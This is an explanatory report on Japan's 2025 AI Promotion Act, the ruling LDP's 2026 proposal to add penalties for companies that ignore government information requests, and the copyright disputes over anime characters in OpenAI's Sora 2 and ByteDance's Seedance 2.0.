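# Japan's LDP proposal for penalties under the AI Promotion Act

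## What was proposed, by whom, and what standing it has

In the spring of 2026, a policy group inside Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) asked the government to consider penalties for companies that do not comply with official requests for information about their artificial intelligence (AI). Officials could already make these requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act of 2025, but a company that refused risked no punishment. The group called such companies bad-faith operators. It pointed to deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) and to AI-made copies of anime characters.

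The request is one paragraph of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* ("AI White Paper 2.0", 2026), which is about forty pages long. Most of the rest covers robots, electricity for data centres, self-driving cars, schools and defence. Japanese white papers usually come from ministries, but this one comes from a party and so has no official standing, although that party leads the government.

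### The AI Promotion Act and the vocabulary of enforcement

Japanese Law Translation (2025) publishes the law in English under a long title about promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. Officials often shorten this to "AI Act"; the LDP calls it the AI Promotion Act, which distinguishes it from the European Union's AI Act. Most of its 28 articles concern the state's own work of supporting research, sharing computing facilities, training people and writing guidelines. They also create an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister as chair and every other minister, and require the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025, according to a later version, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). Companies that use AI in their business have a duty to cooperate with state measures.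 Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice based on its findings. The Act has no chapter on penalties. The law firm White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, described it as Japan's first law expressly directed at AI and noted that it has no monetary penalties.

A duty to cooperate can exist without a penalty because Japanese regulation has several grades of official pressure. An example outside AI shows how they differ. Suppose a ministry hears that a manufacturer's gas heaters have caught fire in several homes. It writes to the manufacturer to ask how many complaints have come in, and the manufacturer does not reply.

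If the ministry can only study the problem and offer guidance and advice, its letter is a request for information. It can write again, or warn the public using facts it has gathered elsewhere, but it cannot punish the manufacturer for not answering. If the statute provides for a report order (*hōkoku chōshū*), the manufacturer must answer, and refusing is punishable whether or not the heaters turn out to be dangerous.

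If the answers show that the valve is clearly faulty, the ministry may issue a formal recommendation to replace it. If the manufacturer does nothing, the ministry may then issue a binding order, with a penalty for disobeying it. Under a scheme of this kind, the statute penalizes the manufacturer for withholding the report or defying the order, but not for the fires. Lawyers call this an indirect penalty. A direct penalty would apply to selling the dangerous heater. Victims of the fires may still sue, and prosecutors may bring charges under other laws.

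The difference has large consequences for AI. An indirect penalty applies only when a company fails to answer an official request or follow an order. Under such a rule, a company whose image generator produced sexual deepfakes would owe nothing if it answered every letter promptly and followed every order. The state would learn how the system works and what the company has done about the problem, and could force a change if the statute also provides for orders. The LDP group mainly wanted to get this information from companies.

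In the Japanese debate, soft law means guidelines and principles that companies follow voluntarily, and hard law means statutes that bind them. Until now Japan has governed AI mainly by soft law, together with older statutes on crime, copyright and particular industries. In April 2026, Clifford Chance's briefing *Still no fines, still no mandates* described Japan's guidelines as free of binding duties and penalties. It added that following them may still help a company, for example if someone later questions whether its directors did their duty after an AI-related incident. Soft law can therefore have indirect legal effects, but it gives officials no way to compel a company to reply, which is what the LDP group was asking about.

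### The party and its AI subcommittee

The LDP is a conservative party that has led nearly every Japanese government since it was founded in 1955. Its president is normally the prime minister. Groups of its legislators specialise in policy fields, question officials and business people, and publish proposals, many of them addressed to ministries run by fellow party members. The group for digital policy is the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society. Its AI and web3 Subcommittee covers AI and "web3", a loose name for internet services that run on blockchains, so its programme also includes sessions on stablecoins and crypto-asset taxation.

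The subcommittee works largely through hearings. An annex to the white paper lists 26 numbered sessions from 23 October 2025 to 23 April 2026, including some that the wider Headquarters held on AI. Guests included Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, in October and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, in March. On 26 February TikTok's Japanese arm reported on Seedance 2.0, a video generator. The Cabinet Office, which handles AI policy across the ministries, presented the draft AI Basic Plan twice.

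The white paper addresses each proposal to a specific part of the government. In the Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), an English overview in slides, the page on enforcement lists the Cabinet Office and the National Cybersecurity Office. The Japanese text is worded as an instruction, saying that the Cabinet Office "is to" consider something, but the party has no legal power to instruct anyone. Only the Diet, Japan's parliament, can create a penalty, and until it does, a recommendation from the LDP binds neither the Cabinet Office nor any company. The party asked the Cabinet Office only to consider effective measures, including penalties, so officials could have met that request in full by studying the idea and rejecting it.

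### How a party paper can become a law

The proposal mattered because LDP papers have an established route into government, which begins with delivery. In May 2023 two project teams of the same Headquarters, both under the legislator Masaaki Taira, took their white papers on AI and web3 to the official residence of Fumio Kishida, then prime minister. nishio's *AI web3 White Paper* reproduces the party's news item about the visit. The following year's paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), is on the website of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, stamped as reference material, so officials and their advisers had a party document among their working papers.

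The AI Promotion Act's own history shows the later stages of lawmaking. In July 2024 the government's AI Strategy Council planned a study group on AI legislation, based on a strategy the Cabinet had adopted a month earlier. Under the terms of reference in the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), academics, lawyers and representatives of industry and consumers were to meet in private, with the Cabinet Office as their secretariat. By January 2025 Cabinet Office officials had a draft bill and had prepared a briefing on it, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government lawyers who vet bills before ministers approve them. The study group's interim report followed in February. The Cabinet then sent the bill to the Diet, which passed it on 28 May.

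By long custom, the Cabinet does not submit a bill until the LDP's own policy bodies have cleared it. Government papers record little of this review. The party can therefore delay or soften a bill before it reaches the Diet, as well as suggest the law in the first place.

The LDP traces the 2025 Act to its 2024 white paper and to a draft "Basic Act for the Promotion of Responsible AI" by volunteers from its working group. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge, credited the experts. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), record him telling the AI Strategy Council on 2 June 2025 that the government had based the bill on their February report. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some of the same people worked with both the party and the government. The 2026 white paper names seven outside experts who helped the LDP subcommittee. Two of them, the law professor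 Naoto Ikegai and the lawyer Keiji Tonomura, were also listed as members of the 2024 study group. Ikegai and another of the seven, a lawyer named Okada, now sit on the government's AI strategy panel, according to the minutes of its first meeting, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025). The panel's chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, briefed the LDP subcommittee in February 2026.

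Because of this overlap, ideas can pass easily from the party to the government, and officials are likely to have heard them before a party paper arrives. The overlap does not prove that party papers cause laws. Parts of an idea can also be left out along the way. In 2026 the LDP was still asking the Cabinet Office to keep considering one part of its 2024 thinking, which was that the most important AI providers would report on their safety arrangements.

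A working group under the AI strategy panel has since taken up the penalty proposal. It began discussing changes to the Act on 28 October 2026 and circulated an outline on 18 November, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The group favoured indirect penalties and limited the new rules to powerful AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or weapons, or that could itself behave in unexpected ways. This scope is much narrower than the LDP's concern with deepfakes and anime. The government planned to publish its overall reform by the end of the year, according to a Kyodo report that IT之家 relayed in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026).

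### Dates

Accounts of the LDP proposal give it different dates, but "the April recommendation" and "the May white paper" are the same proposal at two stages of publication. The subcommittee held its final session on the white paper on 23 April 2026. That same day, Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026), drawing on Japanese media, reported that the panel had prepared recommendations including penalties. The slide overview is dated April 2026. The full text is dated 19 May, when the party released it as part of a larger package called Digital Nippon 2026, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026).

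The word "penalties" appears in the full text but not on the enforcement page of the English overview, which lists only stronger enforcement of Article 16 and an update of the legal system. MLex wrote of possible fines. The party's own word, *bassoku*, covers penal provisions in general, and the party did not specify a type of penalty or an amount.

The best source for the Act's own dates is the Cabinet Office's summary *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (November 2025). Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports the most recent step.

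| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | The Diet passes the AI Promotion Act, without penalties | White & Case |
| 4 June 2025 | The government promulgates the Act; parts take effect | Cabinet Office |
| 1 September 2025 | The whole Act is in force | Cabinet Office |
| 19 September 2025 | The government's AI strategy panel meets for the first time | Cabinet Office |
| 23 December 2025 | The Cabinet decides the first AI Basic Plan | Cabinet Office |
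| 23 April 2026 | The LDP subcommittee compiles its white paper; the press reports the penalty proposal | Liberal Democratic Party; Asia Today |
| 19 May 2026 | The LDP releases the full text | MLex |
| 14 July 2026 | Date of a new version of the AI Basic Plan | Cabinet Office |
| 28 October 2026 | A government working group begins discussing changes to the Act | 日本時事新聞 |
| 11 November 2026 | Its secretariat presents a first draft, including orders with penalties | 日本時事新聞 |
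| 18 November 2026 | The working group circulates an outline with indirect penalties | 日本時事新聞 |
| 27 November 2026 | The AI strategy panel outlines a bill to amend the Act | Jiji Press |

In early December 2026 the bill is still an outline, which the government aims to finalise early and then submit to the Diet.

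## Why the 2025 Act was passed without penalties

More than a year before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, people close to the LDP proposed strict rules for a handful of AI developers, with penalties for breaking them. The Act has no penalties and places one mild duty on almost every business that uses AI.

### The 2024 draft law on frontier models

One of the two project teams under Masaaki Taira published the party's first AI white paper in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The team asked for a national strategy, a central body to direct AI policy, more computing capacity and a study of legal regulation. In the LDP's 2024 white paper, the team claimed that the government had carried out most of this. The government had not yet legislated, but it had set up its AI Strategy Council and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed voluntary principles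 and a code of conduct for developers. After a further party proposal in December 2023, it also founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates the safety of AI models.

In February 2024 five volunteers from the team's working group (four lawyers and the law professor Naoto Ikegai) presented an outline of a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their outline starts from two scenarios in which Japanese officials would lack information. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process launches a service in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the other, an American model causes trouble, and its developer responds first to the American and European authorities, whose laws bind it. Japanese officials learn less, and later, and the harm may spread in the meantime.

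Under the draft, the state would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale or with certain purposes. The volunteers took the seven duties of these developers from commitments that American companies had made voluntarily. A developer would:

- test its models in high-risk areas, using both its own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
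- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training;
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses;
- tell users when a service uses generative AI;
- publish what its models can and cannot do;
- support research on risks to society.

The law would state these duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards.

Designated developers would report regularly on their compliance, either to the state or to a body such as AISI. The state would publish its assessment and could demand corrections. If a developer neglected its duties, or if an incident occurred, officials could order a report or inspect the developer's premises. A developer that broke the reporting duty or disobeyed an order would face an administrative surcharge or a criminal penalty. The volunteers left open the penalty amounts, the size threshold and the law's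 reach abroad. They were also unclear about which breaches would be penalized. In one place they attached sanctions to failures to report and to disobeyed orders, which would be an indirect penalty, but in their summary they referred more broadly to breached duties.

The project team adopted the idea in a softer form. In April 2024 it recommended that guidelines remain the basis of Japanese policy and that the government create only the minimum necessary legal framework for models with extremely large risks. It cited the volunteers' draft, but its recommendation did not mention penalties. The Act that followed still aims to find out what AI companies are doing, but it has no designated developers, regular reports, report orders or inspections, and no way to compel companies to reply.

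### The study group's case against penalties

The government dropped the idea even though it had people who knew it. Three of the five volunteers belonged to the two bodies that issued the interim report on 4 February 2025, the study group on AI legislation and the AI Strategy Council.

The study group began by listing fourteen risks of AI beside the existing statutes that applied to them. For deepfakes, these included the Penal Code's provisions on defamation and obscene material and the law against child pornography. The group found no statute for only one risk, that humans lose control of an AI as capable as themselves. It also listed crimes under the existing laws that had come to light. One person had put celebrities' faces on the performers in sexual videos, and another had written a computer virus with generative AI.

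The group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce but thought they could hold back the industry they applied to. Rules that restrict people's rights must also be precise, so officials need time to define them and cannot easily adapt them afterwards. Guidelines can change quickly but depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The AI Promotion Act takes a middle course that the group also described. It sets out companies' duties without punishing breaches, and the group expected such a statute to have some effect on its own.

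The group's most distinctive argument was that Japanese companies are so anxious to obey the law that a new rule may make them hold back from research or new services more than they need to. It concluded that the state should respect companies' own efforts and regulate by law only where it cannot expect them to act voluntarily.

This is a reasonable case against detailed rules on what companies may build or sell, but a much weaker one against penalties for refusing to answer the government's questions. A duty to answer a specific question is fairly easy to define and does not stop anyone from launching a product. The group did not weigh such an indirect penalty separately. It recognised that the government could not investigate serious incidents without companies' help, and it recommended a legal basis for asking both Japanese and foreign companies for information, with limits to prevent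 officials from making arbitrary requests. It left the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks to the ministries responsible for security.

### Objections in the public consultation

The government consulted the public on a draft of the interim report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 comments and 38 companies and associations sent 340.

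Many individuals wrote that existing statutes and guidelines were not enough and asked for a stricter law, with penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data, and watermarks to help prevent harm from deepfakes. Some objected that the study group had not heard from the people whose work AI developers use for training. These commenters chose to write in, so their numbers do not measure public opinion.

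Companies worried mainly about the burden of answering questions. Amazon wanted the government to ask only for the minimum needed to deal with a specific risk. Yayoi, a maker of accounting software, accepted compulsory investigation powers, but only for cases with grave effects on people's lives, safety, property or other rights. NTT Data, an IT services company, thought voluntary requests should suffice unless a serious violation of people's rights had occurred or was likely. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, opposed all penalties because they might discourage research, and preferred duties without penalties.

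The electronics industry association JEITA pointed out that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use, so the habits of Japanese companies were a poor premise for the policy. This undermines the expectation that a duty without a penalty will work because companies in Japan take duties seriously. However, JEITA did not want harsher rules, and it added that many foreign companies have high ethical standards.

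Officials answered most comments with the standard phrase that the comments would serve as a reference for future policy. They offered the individuals who asked for penalties some additions to the report on possible guidelines for inappropriate outputs and training data, and on examples of crimes that existing law already covered. They did not add a penalty, and by then they had drafted both a bill without penalties and their briefing for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau.

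### Articles 7 and 13

That briefing explains much of the wording. Cabinet Office officials conceived the bill as a law of principles, a type of Japanese statute that sets goals for a policy field and mainly directs the state's own work. They modeled it on a 2014 law on medical research and the health industry. Laws of this type rarely contain penalties, so choosing this form had largely ruled them out before anyone drafted companies' duties.

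Article 7 is still firmer than the 2014 law on which it was modelled. Businesses *must* cooperate with state policy under Article 7, whereas under the 2014 law they need only *endeavour* to do so. Research institutions and ordinary citizens need only make an effort. In explaining the stronger verb, the officials cited the role of businesses in bringing AI from the laboratory into society and did not mention a penalty.

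The article covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in business in any other way. It applies to a frontier developer as well as a bakery that plans to answer customers with a chatbot. The officials chose this breadth because they wanted to promote the use of AI and saw no need to separate present users from future ones. This breadth would have made a penalty hard to justify, because a law that punished any business for failing to "cooperate" with any AI policy would hardly have met the study group's demand for precise rules.

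Under Article 13, the state draws up guidelines in line with international norms such as those of the Hiroshima process. The officials told the Bureau that these norms do not require governments to use compulsion, and that non-binding guidelines were therefore suitable.

The guidelines came in December 2025. The Cabinet Office's outline, presented on 2 December, has separate parts for companies and research bodies, for public authorities and for citizens. Under the outline, companies should be transparent, account honestly for what they do, ensure safety and keep innovating. They should also match precautions to the risk and manage AI consistently from development to use. Arguably, a company that ignores the guidelines fails in its duty to cooperate under Article 7, but the Act attaches no consequence to that failure.

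### Article 16, clause by clause

Article 16 is one long sentence about what the state does. The table splits the text of the January 2025 bill into parts and shows beside them what officials told the Bureau they had in mind. The Cabinet Office's later summary of the Act as passed lists the same main tasks.

| Task of the state | What officials had in mind |
|---|---|
| Collect information on trends in AI research and use, in Japan and abroad | Surveys of developers, public bodies and businesses |
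| Analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use or development of AI has harmed people's rights, and consider countermeasures | Investigations of crimes, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement and similar cases |
| Carry out other studies that help to promote AI | No separate explanation |
| Give guidance, advice and information to research bodies, businesses and others, based on the results | Warnings about cases that may harm people's rights |
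| Take other necessary measures, based on the results | New policies to promote AI and reviews of existing rules |

Article 16 does not itself oblige a company to answer questions. That obligation comes only from Article 7, which requires businesses to cooperate with state policies, including investigations under Article 16. Article 25 also allows the AI Strategic Headquarters to ask people outside government for help when it has a special need, but officials expected to use this mainly to consult experts.

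To see how far these powers go, suppose that a company in Tokyo sells an app that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Fraudsters use it to phone elderly people in their children's voices and ask for money. After hearing of forty such calls, the Cabinet Office asks the company how many complaints it has had, whether it checks that the speaker has consented, and what it plans to change. The company sends a brochure and refuses to say more, citing trade secrets.

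The Cabinet Office can write again and remind the company of its duty to cooperate. It can also test the app, talk to victims, banks and telephone companies, and consult engineers. It can then use what it learns to warn the public about copied voices, revise its own guidelines, propose a new law, or advise the company to require proof of consent.

The Cabinet Office cannot fine the company, search its offices or order it to withdraw the app. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act also forbids officials from treating a company worse for not following their guidance. Under other statutes, the police can still pursue the fraudsters, and the data protection authority can step in if the company has misused the recordings, but the company's silence towards the Cabinet Office gives them no additional powers. The same applies if the company answers every question and then ignores the advice.

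### Can the state "name and shame"?

No article of the January 2025 bill provides for publishing a company's name, whether for refusing a request or for ignoring advice. Commentators often describe the Act as letting the state "name and shame" companies, but the only support for this in the text is Article 16's general wording about providing information and taking other necessary measures.

Those words probably allow officials to name a company in some situations, because a warning about a dangerous service is of little use if people cannot tell which service it concerns. The study group also wanted the government to tell the public what it learned from serious incidents, while taking trade secrets into account. Such notices are meant to protect users.

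Publishing a company's name to punish it for not responding would be hard to reconcile with the Administrative Procedure Act. When Japanese lawmakers want to use publication as a sanction, they normally write it into the statute, often as the step after a company ignores a formal recommendation. The volunteers' 2024 proposal expressly provided for the state to publish its assessments of developers, but the 2025 bill contains nothing similar. A minister's answer in the Diet can show how the government intends to use the general wording of Article 16, but it cannot add a sanction to that article.

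The distinction may matter little to the company in the example, because a public warning that names its app could drive away more customers than a fine would. But officials would first have to establish the facts without the company's help, so the threat of a warning is weakest when the company holds the only evidence.

### The case for the Act and the case against it

Supporters argued that Japan's main problem was too little AI. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the bill put private investment in AI in 2023 at about $0.7 billion in Japan, against $67.2 billion in the United States. It combined this with surveys of use and trust:

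| Share of respondents | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

The government connected the two problems by arguing that if people avoid AI because they distrust it, a law that reassures them will also increase its use. In their briefing, the officials cited a poll from the spring of 2024 in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried, while about 70% of those who had not were more worried than hopeful. The poll fits this argument, but the results would look the same if people lost their fear of AI by using it. Use was also rising before the Act existed. According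 to later Cabinet Office figures, 27% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI in 2024, about three times the previous year's share.

The figures on trust also support a stricter law than the government proposed. People who believe AI needs regulation may find little reassurance in a duty that companies can ignore without punishment.

Supporters' stronger argument was that AI changes quickly. The European Union, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The study group noted that developers had since built highly capable models with less, so a threshold written into a statute could soon miss the systems it was meant to cover. A law based on principles avoids this problem because it sets no thresholds.

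Critics replied that AI was already causing harm. In the consultation, individuals cited deepfakes, on which the Diet also adopted a resolution, and artists who could not afford to sue when AI systems imitated their work. The Nippon Anime and Film Culture Association accused Japan of giving away its own people's rights while calling the content business a key industry. Others wrote that companies would ignore guidelines.

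The critics gave examples of existing law failing but did not measure how often it failed. Many of them wanted to punish conduct such as training on other people's work without permission or making sexual images of real people. A penalty for refusing to give information would not have punished that conduct directly. But the critics had the stronger argument on one point, because such a penalty would have helped officials find out how common the conduct was and what companies were doing to prevent it.

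The Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025 with a clause that allows the government to reconsider penalties. Article 2 of the supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the law is working, in light of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The clause sets no date, so the government could reopen the question of penalties whenever it judged that the voluntary approach had failed. In their briefing, the officials explained that the clause was meant for risks that were not yet apparent, and that the response could include new legislation.

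## AI-made copies of anime characters: Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

The American company OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, four weeks after the AI Promotion Act came fully into force. Sora 2 turns a typed description into a short video with sound, and it launched with an app for sharing the results. Users soon made scenes that closely resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach* and *Spirited Away*, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*, and Comics Beat adds Pokémon and Mario. In February 2026 a Chinese video generator, Seedance 2.0, caused the same problem. These two cases prompted the LDP's complaint about anime.

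### OpenAI and Sora 2

OpenAI's policy for copyright owners caused as much anger as the clips. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that owners had to opt out to keep their work out of the app. Neowin's *"Stop ripping off manga and anime," Japan's government warns OpenAI* reports that Akihisa Shiozaki, a deputy secretary-general of the LDP, tried some prompts and found that Sora 2 drew Japanese characters but refused to draw those of American companies such as Disney. One legislator's trial is weak evidence that OpenAI favoured American owners, especially since Barkin describes a clip that put Ronald McDonald into an American dating show. But the refusals suggest that OpenAI could block a character when it chose to.

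The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on Monday 6 October to prevent copyright infringement through Sora 2, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Minoru Kiuchi, the minister who had been in charge of the AI Promotion Act, announced the request that Friday. By then OpenAI was planning an opt-out system, more openness about training data and stronger filters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2*.

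The government wanted more than that. Digital minister Masaaki Taira, who had led the LDP's first AI white paper, said on television on 12 October that the government had asked OpenAI for an opt-in system, in which a character stays out of the app until its owner agrees. It had also asked OpenAI to let owners request the deletion of clips. Taira thought owners should be paid when users generated their characters, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

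Seventeen publishers, including Kadokawa, Kodansha and Shogakukan, issued a joint statement against Sora 2 and warned of legal action, according to CoinGeek. On 27 October the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body for the film, music, games and publishing industries, wrote to OpenAI. CODA represented 36 companies, including Studio Ghibli (GamesRadar+, *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco and more Japanese companies demand OpenAI*). It demanded that OpenAI not train on its members' works without permission and that it respond sincerely to their complaints about Sora 2's output (CODA, 2025). It also rejected the opt-out policy, because Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and does not excuse an infringer who stops after an objection.

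By then OpenAI had made Japanese characters harder to generate. Members of a government panel on intellectual property and AI expressed doubts about the change on 24 October, according to the panel's minutes, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第８回）* (2025). Kiyoshi Shin, who runs a game company, pointed out that the model could still reproduce characters and that OpenAI had only restricted what users could get out of it. The lawyer Kensaku Fukui added that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, would still draw famous Japanese characters on request.

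Fukuda, a panel member from the Japanese developer Preferred Networks, wondered whether Japanese developers had held back their country's technology by being careful about other people's rights, while a foreign competitor released first and filtered afterwards. He had never heard foreign companies mention Japan's guidelines in his conversations with them. This is one person's experience, but it supports the electronics industry's earlier objection to basing the policy on the habits of Japanese companies.

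The government does not appear to have formally used Article 16 against OpenAI. Shiozaki had written that it should consider doing so only if matters did not improve, to ask about Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and its record of deleting clips. The Decoder reported warnings of legal action under Article 16, but that provision does not provide for legal action.

Citing the article would have changed little, since OpenAI could have declined to answer either way. The missing penalty may therefore have mattered less in this case than the government's willingness to complain publicly. OpenAI responded within weeks by changing its product, though outsiders can check such a change more easily than an answer about training data.

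### ByteDance and Seedance 2.0

Seedance 2.0 comes from ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok. It makes videos of up to 15 seconds from text and uploaded images or clips. Some of its most popular videos showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. In Japan, the press reported on clips of Detective Conan and the superhero Ultraman.

Kimi Onoda, who had succeeded Kiuchi, told reporters on 13 February 2026 that the government could not overlook the use of copyrighted works without permission. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance's New AI Video Model* (2026), officials planned to establish the facts and seek improvements in cooperation with the company. Kwaak (2026) wrote in *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters* that the government had "directed" ByteDance to act. Jiji's milder wording better fits the officials' limited powers.

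It is less clear whether this was a use of Article 16. ForkLog describes a Cabinet Office investigation, and *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, connects the government's monitoring with the AI Promotion Act. Article 16 includes studying cases of harm among its tasks, so officials may well have thought their inquiry fell under it. Neither account establishes that they sent ByteDance a formal information request under the article.

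AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) reports that ByteDance promised to "strengthen current safeguards", but it was responding to accusations from Hollywood. Disney, Netflix and three other studios had sent letters demanding that it stop. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that on 20 February the studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association, wrote to ByteDance that it was still finding infringing clips and needed more than general statements.

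Shinzo reports in *ByteDance limits Seedance 2.0 after Japanese pressure* that a later update blocked prompts for famous characters. He connects the update with protests by the Nippon Anime and Film Culture Association, which had also criticised the government during the 2025 consultation. American studios were threatening to sue at the same time, so it is unclear how much Japanese pressure contributed.

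Nobuaki Yasunaga, TikTok Japan's head of public policy, briefed the LDP subcommittee on 26 February. He attended voluntarily, since a party committee cannot summon witnesses. At the same session, the Cabinet Office presented its plans for a code on transparency and intellectual property. An annex to the LDP's white paper lists Yasunaga's briefing but does not record what he said. In the paper, the party concludes more generally that requests from the government or the party had in some cases brought "a certain degree" of improvement from foreign companies.

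By April, ByteDance had added Seedance 2.0 to TikTok's tools for advertisers, according to Tubefilter's *TikTok is turning ByteDance's AI video generator in a brand's best friend* (2026). EMARKETER's *TikTok rolls out Dreamina Seedance 2.5 as platforms race to automate production* reports that the successor, Seedance 2.5, makes videos of up to 30 seconds and accepts as many as 50 reference files, up from nine. Reference files matter for enforcement because a filter that checks typed prompts for characters' names will not catch a user who uploads a picture of the character instead.

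### How Japanese copyright law treats such a video

Suppose a fan in Osaka types a famous manga hero's name into a video generator and asks for a ten-second clip of him eating noodles. The clip shows the hero's face, hair and costume just as the artist draws them, and the fan posts it on social media. Under Japanese law, whether training the model was legal is a separate question from whether the clip is legal.

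To train the model, the developer copied huge numbers of images and films, probably including pictures of the hero. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act allows anyone to use works without permission or payment if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in them, and this includes copying for data analysis. The reasoning is that copyright protects the value people get from reading or watching a work, and a computer that extracts statistical patterns from a comic does neither. The exception also covers commercial developers. Two lawyers on the panel explained that it does not automatically lapse if the developer copied from a pirate site.

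The exception does not apply where the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The usual example is copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The exception also does not cover training done partly to reproduce the creative expression in the works, such as tuning a model on one artist's pages so that it will draw her hero.

General models such as Sora 2 are harder to judge. The main guidance is a 2024 paper by a subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs, *AI と著作権に関する考え方について*, which does not bind the courts. Under this guidance, a few outputs that resemble training works do not show that the developer meant to reproduce those works, but very frequent resemblance can count as evidence that it did.

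CODA's demand about training depends on this point. It said that a large portion of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese works, and argued that the copying during training might therefore be an infringement. This argument has a basis in existing law if the portion was as large as CODA believed, but if such clips were only occasional, CODA was asking for a right its members do not have under Article 30-4. CODA's public notice gives no figures. A Japanese court might also have to judge copying on American servers under American law, although it would probably apply Japanese law to clips sent to viewers in Japan.

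Article 30-4 does not protect the fan's clip, because people watch it for enjoyment. To prove infringement, the copyright owner must show similarity and reliance.

Similarity means a viewer can directly recognise the original's creative expression in the new work. Copyright covers the drawings of the hero, not the idea of him, so the fan could freely invent a different-looking boy with the same powers or draw a new character in the artist's general style. The clip copies the hero's face, hair and costume, so similarity is easy to prove.

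Reliance means that the new work draws on the original and does not resemble it by chance. Generative AI complicates this test, because a user may never have seen a work that the model learned from. The Council's paper deals with the possible combinations roughly as follows:

| Did the user know the original? | Was it in the training data? | Did the output rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes |
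| No | Yes | Normally presumed, unless the system is technically unable to reproduce it |
| No | No | No, the resemblance is a coincidence |

The fan typed the hero's name, so reliance is obvious. A small advertising agency might instead ask for "a cheerful fox in a raincoat" and receive something very close to a character from a little-known picture book that nobody there has seen. Whether the agency has infringed the artist's copyright then depends on whether the training data included that character.

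The fan is normally the infringer, because the fan decided to make the clip. Making it to watch at home would probably fall under the exception for private use, but posting it would not. The company that provides the generator may also be responsible. This is more likely if its system often produces infringing material, or if the company knows the system tends to do so and takes no precautions. It is less likely if the company has taken measures to prevent infringement. At the October panel, the head of the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat reminded members that providers without guardrails risk liability for infringement. He also said he knew of no Japanese guideline that accepts an opt-out system for output.

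On paper, then, the owners of the Sora 2 characters had a respectable case against OpenAI as well as against individual users.

### Why few rights holders have sued

Months after the 17 publishers' warning, the LDP's white paper still described Japan's record of enforcement through lawsuits as "thin". The party asked the Cabinet Office and the Agency for Cultural Affairs to investigate the legal and practical obstacles to such lawsuits.

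The law itself creates some of the obstacles to suing. To sue a fan, the rights holder must identify an anonymous person who may have little money, while thousands of others post similar clips. The provider can pay, but it is often abroad, and its liability depends on what it knew and what its filters do, which the rights holder cannot see. Yosuke Okada, of the AI company ABEJA, told the panel that few precedents showed companies what they had to do. Rights holders face the same uncertainty when they estimate their chances in court. They also have less reason to spend years on a lawsuit once a provider blocks their character.

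Newspapers have been more willing to sue. In August 2025 the publishers of the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi sued the American AI search company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court. Those suits concern articles a search service retrieves and summarises, so they may settle little about characters a model has learned to draw.

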